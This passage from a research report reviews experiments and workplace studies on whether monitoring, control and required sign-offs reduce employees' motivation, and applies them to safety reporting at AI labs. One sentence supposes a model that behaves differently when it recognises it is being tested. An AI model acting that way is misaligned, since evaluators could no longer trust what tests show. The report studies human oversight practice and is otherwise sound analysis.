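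Later studies have reached different conclusions. De Chiara, Engl and colleagues (2022), in *Control Aversion in Hierarchies*, ran a preregistered variant with 197 participants, mostly students. Average transfers fell from 29.8 without control to between 22.4 and 24.3 with it, depending on who imposed the minimum. They deliberately set a low minimum of 5 because they were more interested in the negative reaction to control than in whether control is profitable. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe laboratory findings from different countries as mixed and suggest that local institutions may affect how people react. Outside the laboratory, *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little support for a harmful effect.

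### Why the results differ

Kessler and Leider tried to explain the conflicting results by varying the game. They recruited 464 people at the University of Pennsylvania, who played 20 rounds with changing partners, sometimes as principal and sometimes as agent. At the start of each round, the two players could agree that whoever became the agent would give 40 of the 120 units. Nothing enforced the agreement, so it worked as a norm. In the basic version, the principal could then require the agent to give at least 4.

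Control did no harm when there was no agreement. Most agents gave almost nothing in those rounds, so they had little to cut, and the minimum raised the average slightly. When there was an agreement, control reduced the average transfer from 28.9 to 23.7, and the share of agents who kept to the agreed 40 fell from 56% to 41%. The fall in the average was borderline in the simplest statistical tests but clear in a regression that compared each agent's own transfers with and without control.

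As in Falk and Kosfeld's original game, players in a separate set of sessions could not make an agreement. Control lowered transfers only from 16.4 to 14.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But even without control, these players gave less than Falk and Kosfeld's, who gave around 25. The original experiment may have found a large effect because its participants already felt that they ought to share.

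The strength of the control also mattered. When Kessler and Leider raised the minimum from 4 to 10, some agents still reacted badly, but the higher minimum got enough from the others to offset most of the loss.

In another version, a minimum applied only if both players asked for it before either knew who would be the agent. Agents who asked for the minimum transferred more on average when the other player had also asked (22.2) than when the other player had not (19.8). Part of this difference arose because the 19.8 was low, perhaps because those agents suspected the other player of planning to be stingy. When neither player asked, the average was about 27. Consent probably removed the harm from the minimum, but the evidence that it reversed the effect is weaker.

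| Experiment | Minimum | Given when free | Given under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and Kosfeld | 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| Falk and Kosfeld | 10 | 23 | 17.5 |
| Kessler and Leider, no agreement possible | 4 | 16.4 | 14.9 |
| Kessler and Leider, after an agreement | 4 | 28.9 | 23.7 |
| Kessler and Leider, after an agreement | 10 | 29.5 | 28.2 |
| De Chiara and colleagues, imposed by supervisor | 5 | 29.8 | 22.4 |
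| De Chiara and colleagues, imposed by chief executive | 5 | 29.8 | 24.3 |

Kessler and Leider conclude that control hurts the principal only when four conditions all hold: people already feel bound to make an effort, one side imposes the control on the other, the control is too weak to secure much effort by itself, and the agent rarely controls others when given the chance.

### Legitimate control

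Employers often justify monitoring by saying that it applies to everyone and protects company property. Schnedler and Vadovic quote a telecommunications company's code of conduct that gives both justifications, and they tested each one at the University of Mannheim. Each participant played once, and agents stated what they would give with and without a required minimum.

In the basic game, which copied Falk and Kosfeld's with a minimum transfer of 10, about 37% of agents gave less under control, and 18% cut their transfer by 10 points or more. The hidden cost averaged 6.9 points. The minimum also forced selfish agents to give more, which added 8.3 points, so the two effects roughly cancelled out for principals who imposed control.

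In a second version, a computer program replaced the agent half the time and always gave as little as it could. The principal had to decide on the minimum without knowing whether she faced the human or the program, so the human agent had less reason to take the decision personally. Only 9% of agents gave less under control, and the hidden cost fell to 2.1 points.

A third version kept the possible payoffs the same but described them differently. The principal began with 20 points, which the agent could take unless the principal imposed control. Only 11% of agents gave less under control, and control had no hidden cost on average. That average was affected by one participant who gave everything when controlled and nothing when free, but even without that person, hidden costs were significantly lower than in the basic game.

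The contrast between 37% and 9% or 11% is a little less striking than it looks, because only about a third of agents in the two modified versions gave more than the minimum when they were not controlled, so at most about a third could have cut back. The groups were also small, at around 33 pairs each. But the result is useful because the theft version kept the same payoffs as the basic game and changed only the apparent reason for the control.

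Principals seem to have understood this. They imposed the minimum in 23 of 33 cases in the basic game, 32 of 33 when it might apply to the computer, and 32 of 36 when it protected their own points. Agents also expected control more often in the computer version. Schnedler and Vadovic suggest that expected control carries less information about what the principal thinks of the agents, which may partly explain why it offends them less.

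Logging everyone's access to model weights would satisfy both conditions, since it singles nobody out and protects valuable company property. It also resembles what OpenAI staff had asked for when they complained about lax security. Searching one researcher's messages after she has criticised a test would satisfy neither, even if the same team did it with the same software.

### The watcher's purpose and position

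In 1993, Michael Enzle and Sharon Anderson tested something closer to actual surveillance. They had someone watch people work on an interesting task, and varied the stated reason for watching. People who thought the watcher wanted to evaluate them or check that they followed instructions were less interested in the task afterwards. Those who thought the watcher was merely curious did not lose interest in the same way. Being watched apparently reduced people's interest only when they believed the observer meant to control them.

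An AI lab can tell its staff that security logs exist to detect stolen credentials and copied files, and it can keep the logs out of performance reviews. It can't plausibly claim to read them out of curiosity. If managers later use the logs to find out who complained to the board, staff will have good reason to rethink what the monitoring is for.

People's relationship with the principal also affects how they react to monitoring. David Dickinson and Marie Claire Villeval found in 2008 that people reacted worse when they knew who the principal was and dealt with that person repeatedly, as Frey had predicted. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer later found stronger reactions among laboratory participants, who could see one another on arrival, than among people who played over the internet.

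De Chiara and colleagues kept everyone anonymous and varied only the rank of the person in control. In their game, a "chief executive" headed two teams, each with a supervisor and a worker. The chief executive could impose a minimum transfer on both workers or leave the decision to the supervisors. Workers gave an average of 24.3 points when the chief executive imposed the minimum and 22.4 when their own supervisor did. This difference is statistically significant but small compared with the drop in transfers that followed control by either of them.

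De Chiara and colleagues offer several explanations that their experiment could not separate. One is that a company-wide rule targets nobody in particular, which fits Schnedler and Vadovic's result. Workers may also hold a supervisor more responsible because she could have left them free. In their summary of the literature, De Chiara and colleagues add that people react less strongly to control imposed by a neutral third party, as an experiment by Burdin, Halliday and Landini showed in 2018.

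On this evidence, a lab would do better to set monitoring rules for the whole company than to let each research manager decide whom to watch. Researchers might also resent monitoring by a separate security team less than monitoring by their own manager, but the team works for the company, so it is not neutral in the way a third party in an experiment can be.

### Whether the most motivated people lose most

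Someone who already does the minimum has no voluntary effort to withdraw, so the loss of effort in these games has to come from people who were giving more. The question is whether most of it comes from the most committed of them.

Kessler and Leider's results support this in part. Control reduced giving only when players had agreed to share, which is when they had most reason to feel obliged. The reduction was concentrated among people who seldom imposed a minimum when they were principals themselves. These players gave about 4.5 units less under control, while players who often imposed one hardly reacted. People who choose to trust others may be more offended when others don't trust them.

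De Chiara and colleagues cite two field experiments that also found that control can reduce effort. In one, online workers recorded details from photographs, and the fall in output came from those who had spent longest on the task before the control began. The fall was also largest on the most difficult photographs. This is worrying for safety work, because a lab most needs extra effort from its staff when hazards are hard to notice.

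Still, most members of a group can carry on as before even if the group accounts for most of a loss. In Kessler and Leider's game, 41% of agents gave the full 40 units they had promised after the principal imposed a minimum, compared with 56% when the principal imposed none, a fall of roughly a quarter. People who give a lot also have more room to cut back, so some of the pattern is arithmetic and isn't evidence about their psychology.

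### Applying the results to AI labs

An AI lab seems to meet at least three of Kessler and Leider's four conditions for harmful control. Many safety researchers presumably feel a strong obligation to prevent accidents, the company decides how it monitors them, and monitoring is a very weak way to obtain safety reports. The fourth depends on whether researchers would control others if they were in charge, which probably varies from person to person.

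The most important difference is that a minimum requirement in the games guarantees the principal some of what they want, while monitoring for theft guarantees no safety reports. A lab may gain from catching thieves, but it gets no guaranteed reports to make up for those it loses if a researcher withdraws. The replications in which the benefits of control made up for the lost motivation are therefore less reassuring for labs than they first appear.

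On the other hand, an agent who gives less in these games keeps the money at the expense of the person who controlled him, so giving less serves both self-interest and resentment. A researcher who stays silent about a dangerous test gains little beyond avoiding effort and trouble, and endangers people who had nothing to do with the monitoring. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that workers in their game may have hesitated to punish the chief executive because an innocent supervisor would lose more. If people hesitate to retaliate when a bystander would lose a few francs, they might hesitate more when lives could be at stake.

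It is also unclear to what extent the games measure crowding out rather than retaliation. An agent who cuts his transfer may care about fairness as much as ever but want to get even. Deci's free-time measure is better in this respect, because his students hurt nobody by putting the puzzles down. Falk and Kosfeld's game also tested a minimum requirement rather than surveillance, since the principal learned how much the agent gave whether or not she had imposed the minimum.

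The people and circumstances in these experiments also differ from those at AI companies. Kessler and Leider's participants earned an average of $17.28 for about an hour and never knew who their partners were. AI researchers work with the same colleagues for years and can lose their careers. Dickinson and Villeval's results suggest that a lasting, personal relationship would make the reaction to monitoring worse. But people who particularly dislike monitoring can avoid companies known for it, so those who work there may mind it less.

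Researchers in the same lab may also interpret and react to a monitoring rule quite differently if they grew up under different political systems. Schmelz, Bowles and Ziegelmeyer (2023) compared East Germans who grew up after 1990 with those who grew up under Communism, using West Germans of the same ages to account for generational differences. They found that the change to liberal institutions strongly encouraged a preference for autonomy.

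Because of these differences, no particular number from the games can safely be applied to an AI lab. As an illustration only, suppose that monitoring reduced safety reporting by the same proportion as control reduced the share of people who kept their agreement in Kessler and Leider's game. The reporting share r would then fall from 0.5 to about 0.37. If the lab also doubled the share of hazards it detects from 20% to 40%, it would miss 38 hazards out of 100, compared with 40 before. For hazards that barely show up in logs, where detection stays at 5%, the number missed would rise from 47.5 to about 60 out of 100.

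## What surveillance does to employees at work

Unlike the laboratory games, workplace studies look at monitoring itself, sometimes over several years, but they often make it harder to tell cause from effect. On average, they find that electronic monitoring makes employees slightly more stressed and does little to improve their work. The results vary widely, depending partly on what the employer monitors and why.

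### Average effects

In the largest of these analyses, the psychologists Daniel Ravid, Jerod White and colleagues pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. Monitored people were more stressed whatever form the monitoring took, but their attitudes were better when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), covered 73 samples and 17,512 people. Being monitored had a correlation of 0.19 with stress and 0.34 with feeling that the employer had invaded one's privacy. Ravid and colleagues also looked at contextual performance, which includes helping coworkers and other contributions beyond a person's assigned tasks. Its correlation with monitoring was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.11.

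Contextual performance is the closest of these outcomes to voluntary safety reporting, and the result gives no sign that monitored people generally stop volunteering. But it comes from only nine samples, and helping a colleague is usually easier than telling a manager that a test is unsafe. Motivation was slightly higher among monitored people (0.09), though Ravid and colleagues warn against generalising from that figure because most of the studies behind it involved continuous monitoring of performance.

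*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples and got similar results. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress and −0.01 with performance. The paper also covered counterproductive work behaviour, meaning deliberate violations of an organisation's norms, such as loafing, wasting its resources or humiliating colleagues. Employers often monitor staff to prevent such behaviour, but monitored employees did slightly more of it. The correlation was 0.09 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.16), based on 11 samples and 2,815 people.

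A correlation of 0.09 means that monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rule-breaking. In a randomly chosen pair of one monitored and one unmonitored employee, the monitored one would be the worse rule-breaker about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. If monitoring reduced researchers' willingness to report hazards by the same amount, the share of undetected hazards they report would fall from 0.5 to about 0.43. In the illustration based on Kessler and Leider's game, it falls to 0.37. Of every 100 hazards that barely show up in logs, about 54 would be missed, up from 47.5.

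Siegel and colleagues also estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and rule-breaking varies widely around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 between studies. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with less rule-breaking in more than a quarter of settings and with considerably more in some others.

It is also unclear how much of the rule-breaking is caused by monitoring. Only one of the studies that measured rule-breaking took place in a laboratory, and most field studies in this area compare people whose employers already monitor them to different degrees. A company with a theft problem has more reason to install cameras, so rule-breaking could lead to monitoring. The studies also relied on employees to report their own or their colleagues' misconduct.

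The harm to satisfaction and stress seems to come largely from monitoring used to judge people's work. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave employees feedback on their performance and −0.02 when it didn't. For job satisfaction, the correlations were −0.31 and −0.10. A log of who opened which file gives researchers no feedback and sets them no targets, so it might cause less stress than the averages suggest.

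### Openness, invasiveness and purpose

Ravid and colleagues call monitoring transparent to the extent that employees know about it, including what the employer collects and why, and invasive to the extent that it intrudes on privacy or autonomy. In their ranking, the most invasive kind targets people's thoughts, feelings or physiology, for example by reading personal e-mails. Tracking someone's body or location comes next, and measuring how they do their tasks is the least invasive. Monitoring is also more invasive if it identifies individuals, the employer sets few limits on who can see the data, or employees have no control over when it happens.

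By these criteria, reading researchers' private messages is far more invasive than logging access to model weights. A lab could make the logging even less invasive by letting only a few security staff see the logs and stating how those staff may use them.

The 2020 version also grouped the studies by the purpose that employers or experimenters gave for monitoring. The table shows the correlations, corrected for measurement error. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

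| Stated purpose | Attitudes | Performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraising performance, preventing losses or raising profit | −0.20* | 0.05 | 0.15* |
| Developing or training staff | 0.20 | too few studies | too few studies |
| Administration or safety | 0.05* | 0.16* | 0.16 |
| None given | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.19* |

Some of these figures rest on only three samples, and most of the differences between purposes could be due to chance. Still, attitudes to monitoring seem worst when it is meant to catch or rank people, or when nobody explains it. Insider-risk monitoring is hard to classify because it aims to prevent losses, which puts it in the first row, but a lab could fairly say that keeping dangerous models from thieves is a safety purpose.

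Two other studies make it doubtful that a good explanation is enough. In their meta-analysis, Siegel and colleagues compared monitoring for performance with monitoring that came without an explanation, and the differences were too small and uncertain to interpret. Siegel, König and Jörg (2025), in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, then surveyed more than 360 blue-collar workers at 29 organisations in Germany. They asked the workers about 15 kinds of monitoring, what they thought the monitoring was for, whether their supervisors consulted them, and how much influence their works council had. (A works council represents employees, and German employers must involve it when they introduce monitoring systems.)

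In the German survey, workers who reported more monitoring were more stressed. The researchers found no evidence that a supportive purpose, a supervisor who consulted staff or an influential works council changed this. Schnedler and Vadovic's experiment and Kessler and Leider's game had suggested that legitimacy and consent matter a good deal. The survey may have been too small to detect such differences. A works council's approval is also a less direct form of consent than two players agreeing on a rule, and AI researchers at a large lab would probably have no more say than the German workers did.

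### Cheating with and without a watcher

In *Stripped of Agency*, Chase Thiel and colleagues argue that monitored people might break more rules because monitoring makes them feel less responsible for their own conduct. They first surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those whose employers monitored them were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose.

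Thiel and colleagues then ran an experiment with another 200 people in the United States to test whether monitoring was the cause. Participants did tasks in which they could cheat, and those told they were under surveillance cheated more. *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) reports that the monitored participants also tended to hold the authority in charge of the surveillance responsible for their behaviour. *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*, an article for managers by Thiel and colleagues, adds that people who felt fairly treated were less likely to lose their sense of responsibility.

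This lost sense of responsibility has something in common with both crowding out and reliance on the monitor. An engineer who thinks her conduct is the security team's business may come to think the same of hazards. If so, telling her what the monitor misses would only partly solve the problem, because she might know that nobody else has noticed a hazard and still not feel that it is her job to report it. Thiel and colleagues did not test this, and cheating on a task for strangers is very different from keeping quiet about a dangerous experiment. Siegel, König and Lazar also included this work in their meta-analysis, so its results are not entirely independent of the average above.

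A 2002 field experiment by Daniel Nagin and colleagues provides some of the best evidence that monitoring can also deter cheating. They worked with a company whose call-centre staff asked people for donations. Staff earned more for securing more pledges, so they had a reason to claim pledges that nobody had made. The company checked by calling back some of the supposed donors. When it let staff believe that it was catching fewer false claims, a significant fraction of staff cheated more.

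A substantial share of employees did not take advantage of the weaker checks, however. Whether they did was related to how they felt the employer treated them in general. Thiel and colleagues also found that fair treatment mattered, although they were studying the harm that monitoring does, while Nagin's team was studying its benefits. A lab that treats its researchers badly might therefore need more monitoring to prevent misconduct and also lose more goodwill by introducing it.

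Neither experiment tested whether monitoring one kind of behaviour affects another kind that nobody monitors, which is closer to the situation in an AI lab. The economists Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder tested this by hiring students to identify euro coins and checking some students' work for mistakes. They also recorded punctuality and theft, which they did not reward or penalise. Checking improved the quality of the work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh. It substantially reduced punctuality whether or not the penalties were harsh, and it had no effect on theft, which about 10% of the students committed.

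Belot and Schröder think the students were retaliating for being distrusted, much like the agents in Falk and Kosfeld's game who gave less when they were controlled. This is a warning for labs because the students cut back on something the checks did not cover. But being late is an easy way to annoy an employer without doing much harm to anyone else. The lack of an effect on theft suggests that people don't retaliate in every way they can, and they may be less willing to do so in ways they consider wrong.

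### Voluntary help in call centres

Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye*, found more encouraging results in two field studies. The first followed call-centre staff over time, and they handled calls better when less time passed between assessments. The second matched data from supervisors, employees and the monitoring systems in two other call centres. Employees whose supervisors used the monitoring system more often did their tasks better and helped more in ways that went beyond their job description (organisational citizenship behaviour). They did not break rules significantly more or less than others.

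Bhave had seen reasons to expect less voluntary help, since monitoring draws people's attention to the tasks it measures. The result may have occurred because supervisors who use the system a lot also take more interest in their staff, give them useful advice and get goodwill in return. In that case, the relationship would matter more than the recordings. The study can't rule this out because supervisors weren't randomly assigned to monitor more or less.

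The call-centre research also compares more monitoring with less, rather than with none, because everyone in these call centres was already monitored. Extra checks may cause little offence where people expect them, but they would be new to a research lab that has relied on trust. A call-centre supervisor can also listen to a call and praise the person who took it, whereas an insider-risk investigator mostly contacts researchers when something looks wrong.

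### What happened when hospitals stopped tracking

Few labs would remove a monitor to test for crowding out, but something close to that happened in the hospitals studied in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017). More than 5,200 nurses and other caregivers in 71 units at 42 hospitals wore badges that recorded when they used a hand-sanitiser dispenser. Over three and a half years, the system captured about 20 million occasions on which someone should have cleaned their hands.

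Hospital units started tracking at different times, which let the researchers separate the effect of tracking from general trends such as a public hygiene campaign. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that average dispenser use rose from 28.4 to 46 times per bed per day when tracking began, while workers without badges did not change their habits. Use kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of tracking, still well above the level before tracking. The researchers calculated that at that rate of decline the gains would take ten years to disappear.

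In nine units, the hospitals stopped tracking individuals, but the dispensers still counted total uses. Compliance in these units fell below its pre-tracking level, according to a conference summary by Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015). If caregivers had only been responding to the badges, compliance should have returned to that level. The further drop suggests that they had lost some of their original motivation.

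Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, explained that earlier work on crowding out had led them to predict a possible fall. Fear of penalties may have replaced the caregivers' own reasons for cleaning their hands, leaving little to motivate them when the tracking stopped. But Dai also acknowledged, in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, that "we do not have the data to get into the underlying psychology". Nine units is also a small, non-random sample. Managers who stopped tracking may also have stopped encouraging hand hygiene in other ways, or staff may have concluded that it no longer mattered to the hospital.

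Habit also complicates the comparison between hand-washing and reporting safety problems. In *Simple Actions, Complex Habits*, Steiny Wellsjo (2021) analysed 123 million hand-washing opportunities for 13,606 hospital workers and found that much of the washing was automatic. Workers were more likely to wash in rooms they had visited often, and compliance was 3 percentage points lower when they covered a shift in another department. A worker had 68 opportunities to wash in a typical 12-hour shift, whereas an AI researcher might have a serious doubt about a test only a few times a year and has to decide consciously whether to raise it.

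Staats and colleagues also found that tracking helped most in units with stronger norms of hand hygiene. This fits poorly with the idea, partly suggested by Kessler and Leider's results, that control does the most damage to the most committed people. Perhaps the staff in those units saw the badges as support for something they already believed in. They may also have lost motivation while the tracking more than made up for it, in which case the loss would have shown only once the tracking stopped.

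That possibility matters for AI labs. The badges recorded the behaviour that hospitals wanted, so fear of being caught could replace lost motivation as long as the badges were in use. A log of file access doesn't record whether researchers report the safety problems they notice, so it can't make up for lost motivation in the same way. If monitoring crowds out researchers' motivation to report, the lab would lose reports while the monitoring is still running.

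### Hiding things from observers

Even well-motivated employees may hide useful information when their managers can see everything they do. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied the world's second-largest phone factory, in southern China. Managers could see across factory floors the length of several football pitches. Hat colours showed everyone's role, and whiteboards and computer terminals displayed each line's output and quality.

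Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the production lines as ordinary workers. Only three senior managers knew who they were. Over 11 working days, the students collected about 800 hours of observations, which they recorded during breaks. They found that workers hid some of what they did from managers, including ways of working that departed from the official method and improved production.

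Bernstein then ran a five-month field experiment that gave groups of workers a little more privacy from people outside the group. Members could still see and learn from one another. Output on their lines improved significantly and stayed higher. He suggests that privacy let workers experiment, solve problems locally and avoid distractions.

According to Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014), employees who feel exposed hide whatever deviates from the norm to avoid having to explain it, and sometimes they stop experimenting altogether. In this report's terms, this is closer to chilling than to crowding out, because the factory workers still wanted to do the job well and kept looking for improvements.

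An AI researcher might similarly hide a shortcut she uses to get around a slow safeguard. If she keeps it to herself, nobody can find out whether the shortcut is harmless or shows that the safeguard doesn't work. Monitoring could then reduce reporting and make the lab's records less accurate. Bernstein cites an older example of inaccurate records from the sociologist Melville Dalton. Factory managers under orders to make surprise inspections phoned ahead to say when they would come, where they would start and which route they would take.

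The comparison is limited because the factory workers hid improvements to speed or convenience, not dangers. Colleagues also need to see some of a researcher's work so they can check it. Bernstein's results support giving small teams some privacy from managers, but not letting individuals work unseen with model weights.

### Monitoring by AI

Most of this research predates systems that can read and assess a whole company's records. To find out what people think of monitoring by AI, Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults. They read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker whose factory was introducing a safety system to detect faulty machinery, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue. The versions differed only in whether trained human supervisors, an AI system or both did the monitoring.

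People who read about the AI system rated the worker's likely job satisfaction 0.15 standard deviations lower than people who read the human version, or about a sixth of a point on a seven-point scale. They also thought the worker would find the job less meaningful (by 0.11 standard deviations) and less useful to society (by 0.10). They expected AI to be as effective as human supervisors at improving safety but less respectful of workers' privacy and dignity.

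The hybrid system did almost as badly as AI alone, although Nikolova had expected a human supervisor to soften these reactions. Satisfaction differed from human monitoring by 0.12 standard deviations, and results on the other two measures were nearly identical to those for AI alone. This matters to labs because Anthropic's insider-risk investigator uses Claude to speed up cases. Keeping a person in charge may be sensible for accuracy and fairness, but it might not make researchers feel much better about the monitoring.

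The effects are small, though, and participants were guessing how an imaginary worker would feel. They had nothing at stake, as in Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' questionnaire, so their answers could exaggerate the reaction. Many AI researchers also use AI agents every day and may find an automated check less strange than the Dutch public does. Some might even prefer to have their messages scanned by software rather than by a colleague, as long as a person sees only the few that raise an alert.

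### From call centres to AI labs

None of these studies counted how many hazards, errors or near misses employees reported before and after their employer began to monitor them, and neither meta-analysis has safety reporting as a separate outcome. Hand hygiene is safety behaviour, but following a rule that a badge can check is different from volunteering information the employer doesn't have. The size and even the direction of any effect on safety reports can therefore only be inferred from findings about stress, cheating, punctuality and helpfulness.

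The participants also differ from AI researchers. Siegel and colleagues note that even the field studies were concentrated in call centres, where the work is highly standardised and employers monitor much of it. Half of the studies in their meta-analysis were from 2009 or earlier, and the average participant was under 29.

The effect of monitoring probably depends on the type of work. In laboratory experiments that Bhave reviews, monitoring generally helped people with simple tasks but not with complex ones. In one experiment, it made people worse at a complex task unless they were monitored as a group. Research is complex work, so an AI lab has less reason than a call centre to expect better performance from monitoring individuals.

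Monitoring can also change what employees think their job is. Bhave describes a 1988 survey by Rebecca Grant and colleagues of monitored and unmonitored employees at the same firm. About 80% of the monitored employees thought their ratings depended mainly on how much they produced, while 85% of the unmonitored employees said work quality mattered most. If a lab used activity logs to judge productivity, researchers might conclude that finishing tests matters more than questioning them. Logs that only the security team can see would be less likely to have this effect.

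The finding on stress is the most likely to apply to AI researchers, because Ravid and colleagues found it across different purposes and types of monitoring. The results on cheating apply less well, because call-centre workers can earn more by inventing pledges, while researchers don't earn more by keeping quiet about a safety problem. Workplace studies have hardly begun to measure the other reasons a researcher might keep quiet.

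## Mandatory sign-offs and legal duties to report

Besides monitoring researchers, a lab can require sign-offs, and the law can require people to disclose what they know. Either requirement could make researchers feel more or less responsible for safety. The evidence suggests that a signature does little by itself, and that its effect depends largely on whether the signer understands the work and can really refuse to sign.

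### How a required approval could weaken responsibility

Suppose an AI lab won't let an engineer start a risky test until she, her manager and a security reviewer have all signed a form. Before the form existed, she had to ask herself whether the test was safe. Now she also has to get the form approved, and the quickest way to do that is to fill in every box. She may gradually start asking whether the form is complete instead of whether the test is safe, since that is easier to answer and to defend if something goes wrong.

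Each signer also has a reason to rely on the others, much as researchers might rely on the monitor. The engineer expects the reviewer to spot anything serious, the reviewer assumes the engineer knows her own test, and the manager signs because the other two have.

Detection rates from Cymek and colleagues' circuit-board experiment give a rough idea of how much this could matter. The rates were 84% for people working alone and 66% for people checking after a robot. If two signers each caught 66% of hazards and their oversights were unrelated, together they would miss about 12% (0.34 × 0.34), still fewer than the 16% that one careful person would miss. Each signer's detection rate would have to fall below 60% before two signatures were worse than one. But oversights are often related, and a second signature adds nothing if both signers read the same summary and it leaves out the hazard.

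A mandatory sign-off could have a worse effect on voluntary reports than on detection. An engineer may take the boxes on the form as a full list of what the company wants to know. If she suspects that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and no box covers that, she may sign and feel that she has done her part. Without the form, she might have mentioned her suspicion to a colleague.

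People may also stop taking rules seriously if they think the rules exist to protect the institution. In an online discussion of safety culture, one participant relayed what biologists had said about rules such as washing for a full 15 minutes after getting something on their hands. Staff who thought they knew how dangerous the material was believed the institution had made such rules to protect itself. Another participant described staff in a high-containment laboratory putting off filter changes on their protective suits, but attributed this to overconfidence after a long period without accidents. These are second-hand anecdotes, but they show that resentment and complacency can both lead staff to neglect safety procedures.

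### How a sign-off could help someone object

An engineer with a vague doubt rarely has an obvious moment to raise it. She might have to interrupt a meeting or write to someone senior, and risk looking difficult. A sign-off gives her a set time to raise the doubt, makes answering part of her job, and lets her object by not signing. In the decision rule above, this reduces the effort of reporting (c) and possibly the chance of punishment (q), since nobody can accuse her of meddling.

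A sign-off can also make it harder for a researcher to stay silent about a doubt. If she has to state in writing that she knows of no unresolved hazard, keeping quiet means lying, and some people who would never volunteer a doubt will refuse to lie about it. This only works if the statement is broad enough to cover what worries her.

Signers also need real authority to object. The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about unmonitored tests could only warn them. If the tests had needed those employees' approval, the executives would have had to persuade them or overrule them openly. Required approval would still mean little at a company that replaces signers who refuse.

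### Enabling and coercive rules

Researchers have long disagreed about how written procedures affect the people who follow them. Some studies link procedures to alienation and stress. Others, including studies of technical professionals, find that procedures reduce alienation by making it clearer what the job requires. Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, argue that researchers had measured the number of rules and paid too little attention to their type. They distinguish enabling rules, which help employees do their work and deal with surprises, from coercive rules, which are meant to extract effort and compliance from people whom managers don't trust.

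Adler and Borys take four distinguishing features from the design of machines such as photocopiers, which users can either understand and fix or only operate. The table shows how these features apply to approving a test at an AI lab.

| Feature | Coercive approval | Enabling approval |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Any departure from the procedure is suspect | Engineers can fix problems, and departures prompt a review of the procedure |
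| Internal transparency | The form lists duties without reasons | Each question comes with its reason and a good past example |
| Global transparency | Signers don't learn who decides or why | Signers can follow an objection to its outcome |
| Flexibility | Every test takes the same steps unless a superior agrees to skip one | Staff choose among several routes, using guidelines |

One company that Adler and Borys studied nearly fit the first account of sign-offs. Its engineers wrote procedures that workers had to sign "as if they constituted a contract". Managers said this provided an audit trail in case of quality problems, while workers thought their superiors were protecting themselves. The engineers gave no reasons for the procedures, and workers often secretly bypassed them.

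At NUMMI, a car plant in Fremont, California, that used Toyota's methods, workers had at least as many rules. But they timed their own work and wrote the procedures with their supervisors. When someone departed from a procedure, the plant took it as a sign that the person needed training or the procedure needed revising. Managers also explained how they judged suggestions, and workers could check a suggestion's progress. An AI lab could likewise explain how it judges safety objections and let researchers check their progress.

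Rules that begin as enabling can become coercive. Another company introduced a system to make engineering design changes easier to follow. Within months, some managers were using it to pressure their own engineers and disparage rival departments. A senior manager had to insist that they treat the procedures as tools, not weapons. Managers at a lab could be tempted to misuse approval records in the same way, especially if the records show whose objections delayed a release.

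Adler and Borys think enabling rules are possible only when employees share the organisation's goals, a condition that may be hard to meet in AI labs. Researchers and executives may agree about preventing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether a release can wait two weeks. Adler and Borys also did not run an experiment that varied only the type of rule, so their theory explains existing findings and cases better than it predicts new ones.

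Research on safety rules suggests something similar. *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013), by Andrew Hale and David Borys (not the Borys who wrote with Adler), contrasts two views of these rules. In one, experts devise rules in advance and treat violations as bad behaviour to be eliminated. In the other, rules develop from practice, and skilled people have to adapt them to circumstances no expert foresaw. Frontier AI research seems to need a good deal of the second approach, because researchers often don't know what a new model will do. Limits on who can copy model weights fit the first approach better, because a lab doesn't want staff to adapt those limits on their own.

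Drew Rae and colleagues (2018) use "safety clutter" to mean procedures, documents and activities that organisations carry out in the name of safety but do not make work safer. They describe three sources: duplication, applying a rule too generally, and specifying more detail than the work needs. Clutter tends to build up because few managers want to be responsible for removing a safety step just before an accident. If an AI lab requires the same attestation for a trivial test as for a dangerous one, staff may learn to sign both without thinking.

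### Surgical checklists

The best-known test of a required safety step involves the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud, some before anaesthesia, some before the first incision and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Its members also introduce themselves by name and role, which is meant to make it easier for a junior person to speak up later.

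Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in rich and poor countries. They compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

The Canadian province of Ontario then required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

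| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

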